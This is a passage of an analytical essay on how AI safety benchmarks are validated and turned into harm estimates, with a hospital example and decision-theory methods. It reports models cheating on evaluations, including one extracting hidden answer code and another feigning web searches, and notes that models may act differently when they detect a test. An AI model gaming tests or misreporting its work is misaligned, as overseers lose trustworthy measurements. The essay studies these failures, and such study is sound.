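In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks, using up to 1,000 items from each, and grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured. They dropped four that were saturated and four whose scores depended on the prompt format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they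 are unrelated.

Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly gave similar results, but safety benchmarks often did not. Correlations were frequently near zero or negative among refusal benchmarks, among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content, and among bias benchmarks. Two overseers who pick different refusal benchmarks could therefore get quite different rankings.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same score format (multiple choice, exact matching of free text, or an AI judge) tended to rank models alike, and that a shared format can predict this agreement better than a shared concept. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When formats were grouped only as AI judge or other, the format coefficient was 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

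Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than the harm they are named for. BBQ is a set of questions about social bias, and companies often report its accuracy score as their only bias result. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also reason badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy had a higher average correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). OR-Bench, a test of wrongful refusal, did well on the same check, correlating much more strongly with other tests of wrongful refusal than with any group of capability tests.

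Low agreement does not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues had to group benchmarks whose developers had often defined their concepts loosely, and two tests in one group may each measure a different part of the same concept well. Either way, an overseer can't substitute one for the other without checking.

A committee with three versions of an assistant can't run this check on its own results, because a correlation over so few systems is very unreliable. When Wang and colleagues had results for only seven models, those that did well at avoiding harmful tasks seemed to do badly at recognising harmless behaviour (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The committee would have to use published results for many models, such as the dataset Desai and colleagues released.

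### Safety scores that track general ability

The best-known failure of discriminant evidence in AI safety dates from 2024. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of several dozen models a general capability score, the single scale that best summarised its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks:

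| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoidance of repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |

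The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for a developer presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and they argued that the benchmarks at the top of this table make this easy to do. A larger model would probably do better on them without any safety work. They also warned that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

Later work supports the finding only for some benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how it is scored. Across 20 models from 2024 and 2025, balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the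 share of safe records correctly labelled safe had a correlation of 0.16.

The same study points to an error in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It also recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's score does not count refusals separately, so a weak agent could look safe because it tries harmful tasks and fails. Making that agent more competent could then make it more dangerous, even if it refused harmful tasks as often as before.

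Whether a correlation with capability matters depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its safety research worked, a high correlation is a serious problem, because ordinary progress in capability would explain the score. The hospital has less reason to care, because if a more knowledgeable assistant gives fewer wrong doses, patients are better off whatever the cause. A good measure of wrong doses should also correlate quite closely with medical knowledge.

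### Predicting what happens after release

The most direct check is to predict from the test how often a failure will occur in real use, then count how often it does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Developers have the best data for this check, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model.

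OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of challenging prompts, chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, those prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time. The prompts may have done worse partly because they were less realistic. A model asked to spot tests labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations, and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

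The simulation was much worse at predicting exact rates. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but mostly because some failures are far more common than others in every model. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

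Two limits would remain. The same AI grader produced both the predictions and the outcomes, so the study shows that one can predict what the grader marks as misbehaviour, which may differ from harm to users. Also, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) accepts much of the criticism of safety tests but rejects the conclusion that they are nearly worthless. It argues that people should ask which claims a given test can establish, and that existing public benchmarks could already be adequate for frequent kinds of harm. That seems right for common errors such as misquoted doses, which a few thousand test conversations would reveal, but it is no reassurance about rare disasters.

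Overseers outside the company can do a weaker version of this check. Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The hospital could do something similar with its patients' past messages, with their consent, and compare the predictions with results from the first weeks of the trial.

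### When a mixed score is still useful

A score can be useful even if it combines several different things. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, such as heart rate and breathing. The signs need not rise and fall together, and a midwife can use the total to decide whether a baby needs help without believing that a single underlying quality causes all five. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that a mixed safety score can rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

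This defence works only if somebody chose the components and their proportions for the decision at hand. HarmBench weights each kind of harm by its number of items. A model that failed all 56 chemical and biological items and passed everything else would score 86%, while one that failed all 100 copyright items and passed everything else would score 75%. The model that helps with chemical weapons would therefore rank as safer, and few overseers would agree with that ranking.

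A mixed score is good enough for deciding which of 50 models to examine more closely, as long as low-scoring models get a closer look and high-scoring ones aren't ruled out. It can also warn a developer early that a new version has become worse in some respect, and the developer can then look up which items changed. It is a poor basis for any decision that depends on one kind of harm, such as whether to let a model answer chemistry questions. To choose between versions A, B and C, the hospital needs separate scores for the harms its patients face, because in a mixed score, excellent performance at refusing to print song lyrics could offset bad advice about medicines.

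## Turning test scores into amounts of harm

Suppose the hospital now has a separate, well-checked score for dangerous advice, on which version A fails 2% of the test items and version B 5%. Those percentages can't be weighed yet, because somebody chose the test prompts, often for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the company's challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.5 failed on 7.5% of OpenAI's challenging prompts about sexual content, but in a simulation of its ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.05%, which is 150 times lower.

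To compare different harms, the committee needs amounts:

harm = occasions × share of occasions that go wrong × average severity

Say patients send 40,000 messages during the trial, and 800 of them ask about medicines in a way that could lead to dangerous advice. If the test rates held for those messages, A would give 16 dangerous answers and B would give 40. Nurses can judge how bad 24 extra dangerous answers would be and compare them with hours of saved work, which they can't do with a difference of three percentage points on a benchmark.

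### What counts as a failure

The share that goes wrong depends on a counting rule, which can affect it more than the system's behaviour does. In an extreme case, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR wanted to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Overseers use this measure of capability to judge whether a model could do dangerous work unaided. However, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

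| How METR scored an attempt that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating is not a neutral compromise, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. How to count cheating depends on the decision the estimate is meant to inform. Someone who wants to give the model unsupervised work should count cheating as failure, since the work would not get done properly. Someone who worries about the model breaking into computer systems has reason to count at least some of it as success, because finding and exploiting a flaw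 in the test environment takes the same skill.

The hospital also has to choose whether to count failures by reply or by conversation. If 1% of replies are dangerous, and a conversation contains ten replies that fail independently, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of conversations contain at least one dangerous reply. Either figure could appear in a report as "the failure rate". The committee must also decide how to count half-failures, such as a correct dose without the warning that should go with it. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply and 0 for harmful compliance, but its main metric, the refusal rate, counts only the replies that score 1. Subtracting that rate from 100% to get a harm rate therefore counts every ambiguous reply as harmful.

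### How often the occasion arises

Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment for exposure:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Two of the four results in their main table do not equal the products of the inputs listed beside them, so the last column here gives recalculated products.

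| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

The printed results make violence and extremism nearly ten times as frequent as sexual content, but the recomputed results make sexual content about six times as frequent as violence and extremism. The discrepancy seems to come from a swap between two rows, because the paper's appendix gives the model a refusal rate of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence. With those rates, the results are 1.15 × 10⁻² for sexual content and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for violence. Sexual content ranks first in both the recomputed results and those based on the appendix's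 rates, and the appendix also describes it as the larger exposure.

The adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate within a category by the same number, so it can change which model does better only when categories are added together. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests on average across the four categories, compared with 82.9% for the small version of Llama 3. But Opus refuses less of the sexual content, which is by far the most common kind, so its calibrated frequencies add up to about 20 unrefused requests per 1,000 queries, compared with 14 for Llama.

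The formula assumes that real requests fail at the same rate as test prompts, and the 150-fold gap in OpenAI's figures shows how wrong that can be. Its result also depends on whose conversations are used to estimate prevalence. WildChat's users shared their chats in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT, and a hospital's patients will ask about other things. Even so, when Williams and colleagues had newer models answer those old conversations, the results correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less in real use, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to rank problems roughly, but not to choose between two versions that are close.

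### How bad each failure is

Adding up those frequencies treats a sexual story and encouragement to self-harm as equally bad. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by reference to research, industry standards or usage policies. Some developers separate serious failures from minor ones. For instance, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

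Labels such as "low" and "high" rank failures but don't show how many minor ones are as bad as one serious one. For their benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues started from the four action levels of CANS-MH, a clinical assessment of young people's needs. They used experts' judgements to convert levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. On this scale, one failure at level 3 is as bad as ten at level 1, or two and a half at level 2.

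The spacing between levels can determine which assistant is rated worse. Suppose one assistant has a single failure at level 3 and another has eight at level 1. The experts' scale gives them totals of 1 and 0.8, so the first is worse. With equal steps (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), the totals are 1 and about 2.7, so the second is worse. Analysts who average the raw grades from 0 to 3 are using equal steps, whether or not they meant to. The hospital's nurses, who grade delayed treatment from 0 to 4, would need to say how many cases of each lower grade they would accept to avoid one case of grade 4.

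### From a failure rate to dollars

Severity can be measured in money, which already has a unit. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly copyright liability of a medium-sized platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo. They round each factor to a power of ten, or half of one, and get about $10,000. The table uses their unrounded inputs.

| Step | Factor | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year (1,000 daily users, ten queries each) | 3.65 million | 3.65 million queries |
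| Share that use a known jailbreak pattern, from WildChat | 1% | 36,500 queries |
| Share of copyright jailbreaks that succeed, from HarmBench | 0.6% | 219 failures |
| Share of infringements that lead to liability | 0.2% | 0.44 cases |
| Typical award of damages | $31,591 | About $14,000 |

The factor in the second row is the weakest. It should be the share of queries that are both jailbreaks and requests for protected text, but Yu and colleagues say no reliable estimate exists, so they use the share of queries that are jailbreaks of any kind. If only one jailbreak in ten sought protected text, the liability would fall to about $1,400. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out people who ask for a paywalled article without using a jailbreak.

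The 0.2% comes from dividing 3,944 federal copyright cases a year by about two million takedown notices, but many infringing replies in private chats will never prompt a notice. The $31,591 award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. An expected loss requires the ordinary mean, which is much higher when a few awards run into millions. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithmic scale) with the spread the paper gives, the mean is about $400,000 and the yearly liability about $180,000.

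Yu and colleagues present the estimate as an illustration, which is useful because a reader can replace any factor and see the effect. The estimate measures the platform's loss rather than the writers', so copying a book adds nothing to it if the writer never finds out. An overseer who wants to protect writers would have to drop the row on liability and find a different measure of severity.

### The same failure rate with 14 times the burden

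The teenagers' benchmark combines exposure and severity to estimate a monthly burden of potential harm for three current chatbots. The burden is the estimated number of interactions multiplied by the severity of the scenario and by how far the replies fall short on five dimensions of competence. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the "good" standard of competence 12.5% of the time, but Yu and colleagues estimate a burden about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol.

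The burdens differ because more teenagers use ChatGPT. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 59% had ever used ChatGPT and 3% had ever used Claude, a ratio of about 20. Since the burden differs by a factor of only 14, Claude's severity-weighted shortfall per interaction must be about 40% larger, even though the failure rates are identical. A pass rate can't show this because it records whether a reply fell short but not by how much.

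The same table lists Gemini's reach as 10%, which is probably a misprint, because Faverio and Sidoti report 23%. The table also gives Gemini 14,000 monthly interactions, which appear to include only those below the standard. A reach of 23% matches that count, while 10% would give about 6,000. The estimate that Gemini's burden is about seven times Claude's therefore seems to be based on the correct figure.

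The right number to use depends on who is choosing. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first has good reason to look at the total burden. A parent or a hospital choosing a chatbot should look at the harm per interaction, since Claude's total is low mostly because few teenagers use it. If everyone moved from ChatGPT to Claude, these estimates imply that the total burden would rise.

The exposure figures are rough. "Ever used" counts a teenager who tried Claude once the same as one who talks to it every night, and it doesn't show which chatbot teenagers talk to about suicide. The number of users also comes from a different age group. Yu and colleagues attribute 5.4 million users to "U.S. teens", but that estimate covers ages 12 to 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *13% of youths turn to AI for mental health advice*. The estimate is out of date too. RAND's *Nearly 1 in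 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share seeking mental health advice from chatbots rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, to about 8.2 million people. With that number of users, every burden in the table would be about 50% larger, without any change in the models.

### What zero failures proves

If version A gives no dangerous advice in 300 test conversations, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 300 clean trials 5% of the time:

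(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or eight of the hospital's 800 risky messages. When there are no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 conversations covered only 30 situations, each worded ten ways, and the assistant handled every wording of a situation alike, the hospital would effectively have 30 trials, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

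For a single best estimate, Williams and colleagues add half a failure and one trial, so 0 failures in 300 trials becomes 0.5 / 301, or about 0.17%. Without this adjustment, multiplying by a zero failure rate would make the estimated harm zero. The upper limit matters more if the harm is severe.

Sampling error is often the smaller part of the uncertainty in a harm estimate. If an estimate multiplies four numbers that could each be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. Yu and colleagues suggest that evaluators add a safety margin, as engineers do, and treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. The margin is sensible, but a benchmark failure rate isn't always a lower bound. OpenAI's challenging prompts produced a failure rate far above the one in ordinary use, so an evaluator has to know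 how the prompts were chosen before deciding whether a score is too high or too low.

### Straight and curved value functions

Once the committee has converted the test scores into an amount of harm, it must choose the shape of the value function. A straight line is the natural choice when the metric counts injuries of similar severity, since the tenth injured patient matters as much as the first. A curve is easier to justify when the metric is a proxy and harm doesn't rise in proportion to it.

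Suppose nurses check an AI assistant's replies and can catch a few errors a day. A low error rate then does little damage, but harm climbs quickly once the nurses can't keep up. When an attacker can retry, harm instead climbs fastest at low success rates. A jailbreak that works 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Cutting the success rate to 9% only lowers that chance to 99.1%, while cutting it to 1% lowers it to 39.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few percentage points.

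The choice can decide which version wins. Take weights of 0.50 for harmful compliance and 0.25 each for wrongful refusal and unauthorised actions, keep straight lines for the last two, and change only the first, where x is the harmful compliance rate in per cent:

| Value function for harmful compliance | Value of A (2%) | Value of B (5%) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 1 − x/10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
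| Early failures matter less: 1 − (x/10)² | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.705 | 0.750 |
| Early failures matter more: (1 − x/10)² | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.500 |

The straight line gives a tie, and the two curves break it in opposite directions. To find out which shape fits, an analyst can ask the committee what rate it considers halfway in value between 10% and zero. An answer of 5% supports the straight line, an answer near 7% supports the first curve, and an answer near 3% supports the second. The analyst should also ask for the committee's reason. If it chose a curve because some failures are very serious, and a severity scale already accounts for that, the seriousness is counted twice.

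### Whether expected harm hides catastrophes

All the estimates so far are averages, and an average can hide very different risks. One assistant might injure ten patients every year, while another injures nobody in most years but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring 10,000. Both have an expected harm of ten injuries a year, yet many people would refuse the second. The second pattern is realistic for software because a model that has learned a wrong dose may repeat it to everyone who asks, whereas a nurse's mistake usually affects one patient.

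A committee can express its aversion to disasters by counting them more than proportionally, but the answer then depends heavily on the curve it chooses to relate the number of injuries to their badness. If badness grew with the square of the number of injuries in a year, the second assistant would be 1,000 times as bad as the first. Reporting the size and probability of the worst outcomes beside the average is more informative, because people who disagree about the curve can still use the estimate.

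Finding the 1 in 1,000 is the harder problem. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. If 0.5% of the hospital's messages mentioned self-harm, and the assistant failed on 3 of 1,000 such messages, those failures would make up 0.3% × 0.5% of all messages, or 1.5 per 100,000. A random sample would need 200,000 messages to include 1,000 that mention self-harm. Oversampling doesn't help if a new feature causes a failure that no past conversation would trigger.

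For harms without a usable record, researchers have asked experts for estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop that linked AI models' results on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to a probability in a model of cyber risk. The paper calls this a preliminary demonstration.

 

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) replaces the human experts with language models. Its checks include whether the models' estimates rise with the difficulty of the benchmark task and follow trends similar to those of human groups. Such checks can expose incoherent estimates, but confirming that the probabilities are right would require a record of real attacks.

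Some critics would go further and abandon the probabilities. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that this kind of risk assessment may not suit AI because failures emerge from interactions among people, institutions and software rather than from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and add safety factors and qualitative analysis. This reply is persuasive for common failures, because an overseer can count them and correct the estimates. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened. An overseer may do better to set a threshold for that risk that a system must meet however well it scores on other measures.

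## Checking whether the objectives can be valued separately

The hospital's committee can now turn each metric into an amount of harm and give that amount a value. Adding these values assumes that the relative worth of two improvements never depends on how the system does on the remaining metrics. Sometimes this is false in a way that no choice of weights can fix, so the committee should check it before anyone argues about weights.

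### What a weighted sum assumes

Suppose two versions of an assistant have the same rate of unauthorised actions but differ on harmful compliance and wrongful refusal. In the additive formula, unauthorised actions contribute the same amount to both totals, so the formula ranks the versions the same way whether both take no unauthorised actions or both take ten per 1,000 tasks. If the committee's own ranking would change between these two cases, the formula doesn't represent its values.

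Preferential independence is the general form of this requirement. A group of metrics is preferentially independent of the rest if the committee's ranking of options that differ only on that group doesn't depend on the levels at which the other metrics are fixed. If this holds for every group, the metrics are mutually preferentially independent. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that an additive value function then exists, under some technical conditions. At least three metrics must matter to the committee, and it must be able to rank any two options. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Its ranking must be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in a score never reverses a clear preference. A committee that would accept any number of wrongful refusals to avoid the slightest rise in harmful compliance violates continuity.

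Keeney and Raiffa's book shows that it is enough to check a chain of overlapping pairs of metrics, each pair against all the other metrics. Eight metrics therefore need seven checks, rather than one for each of the 254 groups they form, and three metrics need two.

### A filter that is worth having only sometimes

Suppose a model drafts harmful answers to some requests, and a separate filter checks each draft before the user sees it. An evaluator scores the whole system on three metrics: harmful drafts per 1,000 requests, the share of harmful drafts that the filter misses, and wrongful refusals. A stricter filter setting cuts the share of harmful drafts missed from 50% to 10%. It also blocks more legitimate answers, and the evaluator considers those extra wrongful refusals as bad as 2 harmful answers per 1,000 requests.

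| Harmful drafts per 1,000 requests | Reach users, 50% missed | Reach users, 10% missed | Harmful answers prevented | Cost of extra refusals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | −1.6 |

The stricter filter is worth having if a model drafts more than 5 harmful answers per 1,000, so it is worth having for the model that drafts 10 but not for the one that drafts 1.

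No additive score can agree with both verdicts. Let v₂ and v₃ be the weighted values of the miss share and of wrongful refusals. For the model with 10 harmful drafts, the score must satisfy

v₂(10%) + v₃(more refusals) > v₂(50%) + v₃(fewer refusals)

and for the model with 1 harmful draft, it must satisfy

v₂(10%) + v₃(more refusals) < v₂(50%) + v₃(fewer refusals)

The draft-rate term cancels from both lines, which leaves a contradiction. Changing the weights or using curved value functions doesn't remove it, because the argument holds for any v₂ and v₃.

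Taking logarithms turns the product of the draft rate and the miss share into a sum, which works for ranking systems on those two metrics alone. The contradiction returns when wrongful refusals are added as a third metric, because the evaluator trades them against the number of harmful answers, not its logarithm.

### Merging the metrics that interact

Lowering the draft rate and lowering the miss share both serve to reduce the number of harmful answers that reach users. The Department for Communities and Local Government recommends merging criteria that depend on each other if the merged criterion is independent of the rest. Here the merged metric is the draft rate multiplied by the miss share.

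Say the stricter filter raises wrongful refusals from 40 to 80 per 1,000 requests. The evaluator's judgement then makes 20 wrongful refusals as bad as one harmful answer. If that rate holds throughout, the total burden is

harmful answers that reach users + wrongful refusals / 20

Both verdicts are now correct. The stricter filter lowers the burden from 5 + 2 = 7 to 1 + 4 = 5 for the model with 10 harmful drafts, and raises it from 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 to 0.1 + 4 = 4.1 for the model with 1 harmful draft.

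With only two metrics left, Debreu's result for three doesn't apply, so the evaluator has to check the exchange rate between them directly. A curved value function can represent a rate that changes as refusals increase, but not if that change also depends on how many harmful answers get through.

Measuring the merged metric directly, by sending requests to the complete system, is better than multiplying two separate test results. Multiplying assumes that the filter misses the same share of every model's harmful drafts, but a more careful model may draft fewer harmful answers, and those may be harder to spot. The evaluator should still report the draft rate and the miss share, but leave them out of the sum. If the developer also sells the model without the filter, buyers of that version need the draft rate.

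The department also suggests rejecting every option that falls below a minimum level, which it expects will usually restore independence, but that wouldn't be enough here. If the evaluator rejects any model with more than 4 harmful drafts per 1,000, the stricter filter is never worth its extra refusals, so that particular conflict disappears. But a gentler filter that misses the same share of harmful drafts, and whose extra refusals are only as bad as 1 harmful answer per 1,000, would be worth having at 4 harmful drafts per 1,000 but not at 2.

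### Questions that reveal dependence

The department's test is to ask whether people can score the options on one criterion without knowing the scores on the others. Asked loosely, this question would miss the problem with the filter. Everyone agrees that missing 10% of harmful drafts is better than missing 50%, whatever the draft rate. The draft rate only affects how much better it is, so an evaluator learns more by asking about trades. For the hospital's assistant, the questions might be:

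- Suppose the assistant takes no unauthorised actions. Would you accept a rise in wrongful refusals from 4% to 10% to cut harmful compliance from 5% to 3%?
- Would you give the same answer if it took 10 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks?
- If not, what changed your mind?

The evaluator then holds harmful compliance fixed and asks about a trade between the other two metrics. The trades should be hard to decide, because people will accept a very good one at any level of harmful compliance. One changed answer doesn't prove dependence, since people's judgements can also vary between occasions.

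The right response to a changed answer depends on the reason for it. A nurse might say that an assistant that exceeds its permissions so often probably gives worse advice than the test found. She is using one metric as evidence about another, and the remedy is a better estimate of how often the advice is dangerous. Or she might say that dangerous advice does more damage when the assistant can also cancel the appointment at which a doctor would have caught the mistake. In that case the harms interact, and the committee needs a single metric that covers both, such as the number of patients harmed.

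The same questions can expose double counting. If two criteria reflect the same value, people who score an option on one will want to look at its score on the other.

### Why low correlation doesn't settle the matter

Researchers sometimes defend adding components together by showing that they are uncorrelated, but this doesn't establish that they can be valued separately. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports 1,584 simulations in which ten AI agents respond to increasing coercion in a residential facility. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment.) The main index of "collective pathology" adds the standardised rates of private monologue and sexual content and subtracts the rate of protective speech. The correlations between these components are −0.078, −0.229 and 0.192, which Fukui describes as "supporting the additive composite formulation".

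Low correlations show that the three components carry mostly different information, but not that more monologue is equally bad at every level of protective speech. Fukui's interpretation suggests that the combination matters. A second index, for "dissociation", adds protective speech instead of subtracting it, because Fukui sees protective talk together with private monologue as a sign of agents that recognise a problem without acting on it. But a sum can't distinguish that combination from a high score on one component alone. With sexual content at its average, a group of agents that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both monologue and protective speech scores 3 on this index, and so does a group that is 3 standard deviations above average on protective speech and average on monologue.

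Fukui also recalculated the main index with 27 sets of weights, and the difference between two groups of languages remained statistically significant with all of them. However, every version is a weighted sum, so this tests the choice of weights but not the decision to add the components together.

In the filter example, the draft rate and the miss share might be uncorrelated across 50 systems because separate teams build the models and the filters. The value of a stricter filter would still depend on the draft rate.

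Metrics can be separable even if they are correlated across the options the analyst happened to measure, because separability depends on what the decision maker values. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a drug company that scores new compounds on commercial value and unmet medical need, which tend to rise together. To find out whether the company is counting one thing twice, the analyst describes two compounds with the same expected financial return, one of which meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it values medical need for reasons besides money, and the company can keep both criteria.

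### When the outcomes are uncertain

Before a release, the committee doesn't know what the results will be, so it has to rank gambles. To do this it needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the better gamble has the higher average. An additive utility function requires additive independence, a stronger condition than mutual preferential independence. Additive independence means that the ranking of gambles depends only on the chances of each level on each metric, not on which levels occur together.

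Suppose release X has a 50% chance of going well on both dangerous advice and unauthorised actions, and a 50% chance of going badly on both. Release Y will go well on one and badly on the other, with even odds of either. Each metric has a 50% chance of going well under either release, so an additive utility function must rate X and Y equally. A hospital that could cope with one kind of failure but not both at once would prefer Y.

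A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, allows for such preferences. For every group of metrics, the ranking of gambles over that group must stay the same at every fixed level of the other metrics. The utility function then has either the additive form or this multiplicative one:

1 + k·u(x) = Π [1 + k·kᵢ·uᵢ(xᵢ)]

Here uᵢ is the utility for metric i alone, from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the overall utility when metric i is at its best and all the others are at their worst. The constant k follows from the requirement that u equals 1 when everything is at its best. With two metrics, the formula becomes

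u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁·k₂·u₁·u₂

If "well" means the best level and "badly" the worst, the two releases compare as follows:

| Value of k₁ and k₂ | Resulting k | Utility of X (both or neither) | Utility of Y (exactly one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 (additive) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.82 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The last row fits the hospital. The first row fits a buyer who has little use for good performance on one metric without good performance on the other.

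The multiplicative form doesn't fit the filter example either. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so when outcomes are known, this form ranks systems exactly as some additive score would and leads to the same contradiction.

### What the alternatives cost

If merging the metrics doesn't make sense, the evaluator can add interaction terms to the sum. The multilinear form has a separate coefficient for each metric, each pair and each larger group. It can represent the filter example with one interaction term, between the draft rate and the miss share.

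The Choquet integral is another option. In *Systematic benchmarking of quantum computers*, Lorenz, Monz and colleagues (2025) list a method based on it, called MYRIAD, among the ways to combine quantum computer benchmarks, and note that it can represent criteria that interact, while simple additive weighting assumes independence. The evaluator gives a weight μ to every group of metrics as well as to each metric alone, then sorts an option's values from lowest to highest, multiplies each step between them by the weight of the group of metrics that reach the higher value, and adds the results.

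Version A from the earlier example has values of 0.30 for wrongful refusal, 0.60 for unauthorised actions and 0.80 for harmful compliance. Its score is

0.30 × 1 + (0.60 − 0.30) × μ(unauthorised actions and harmful compliance) + (0.80 − 0.60) × μ(harmful compliance)

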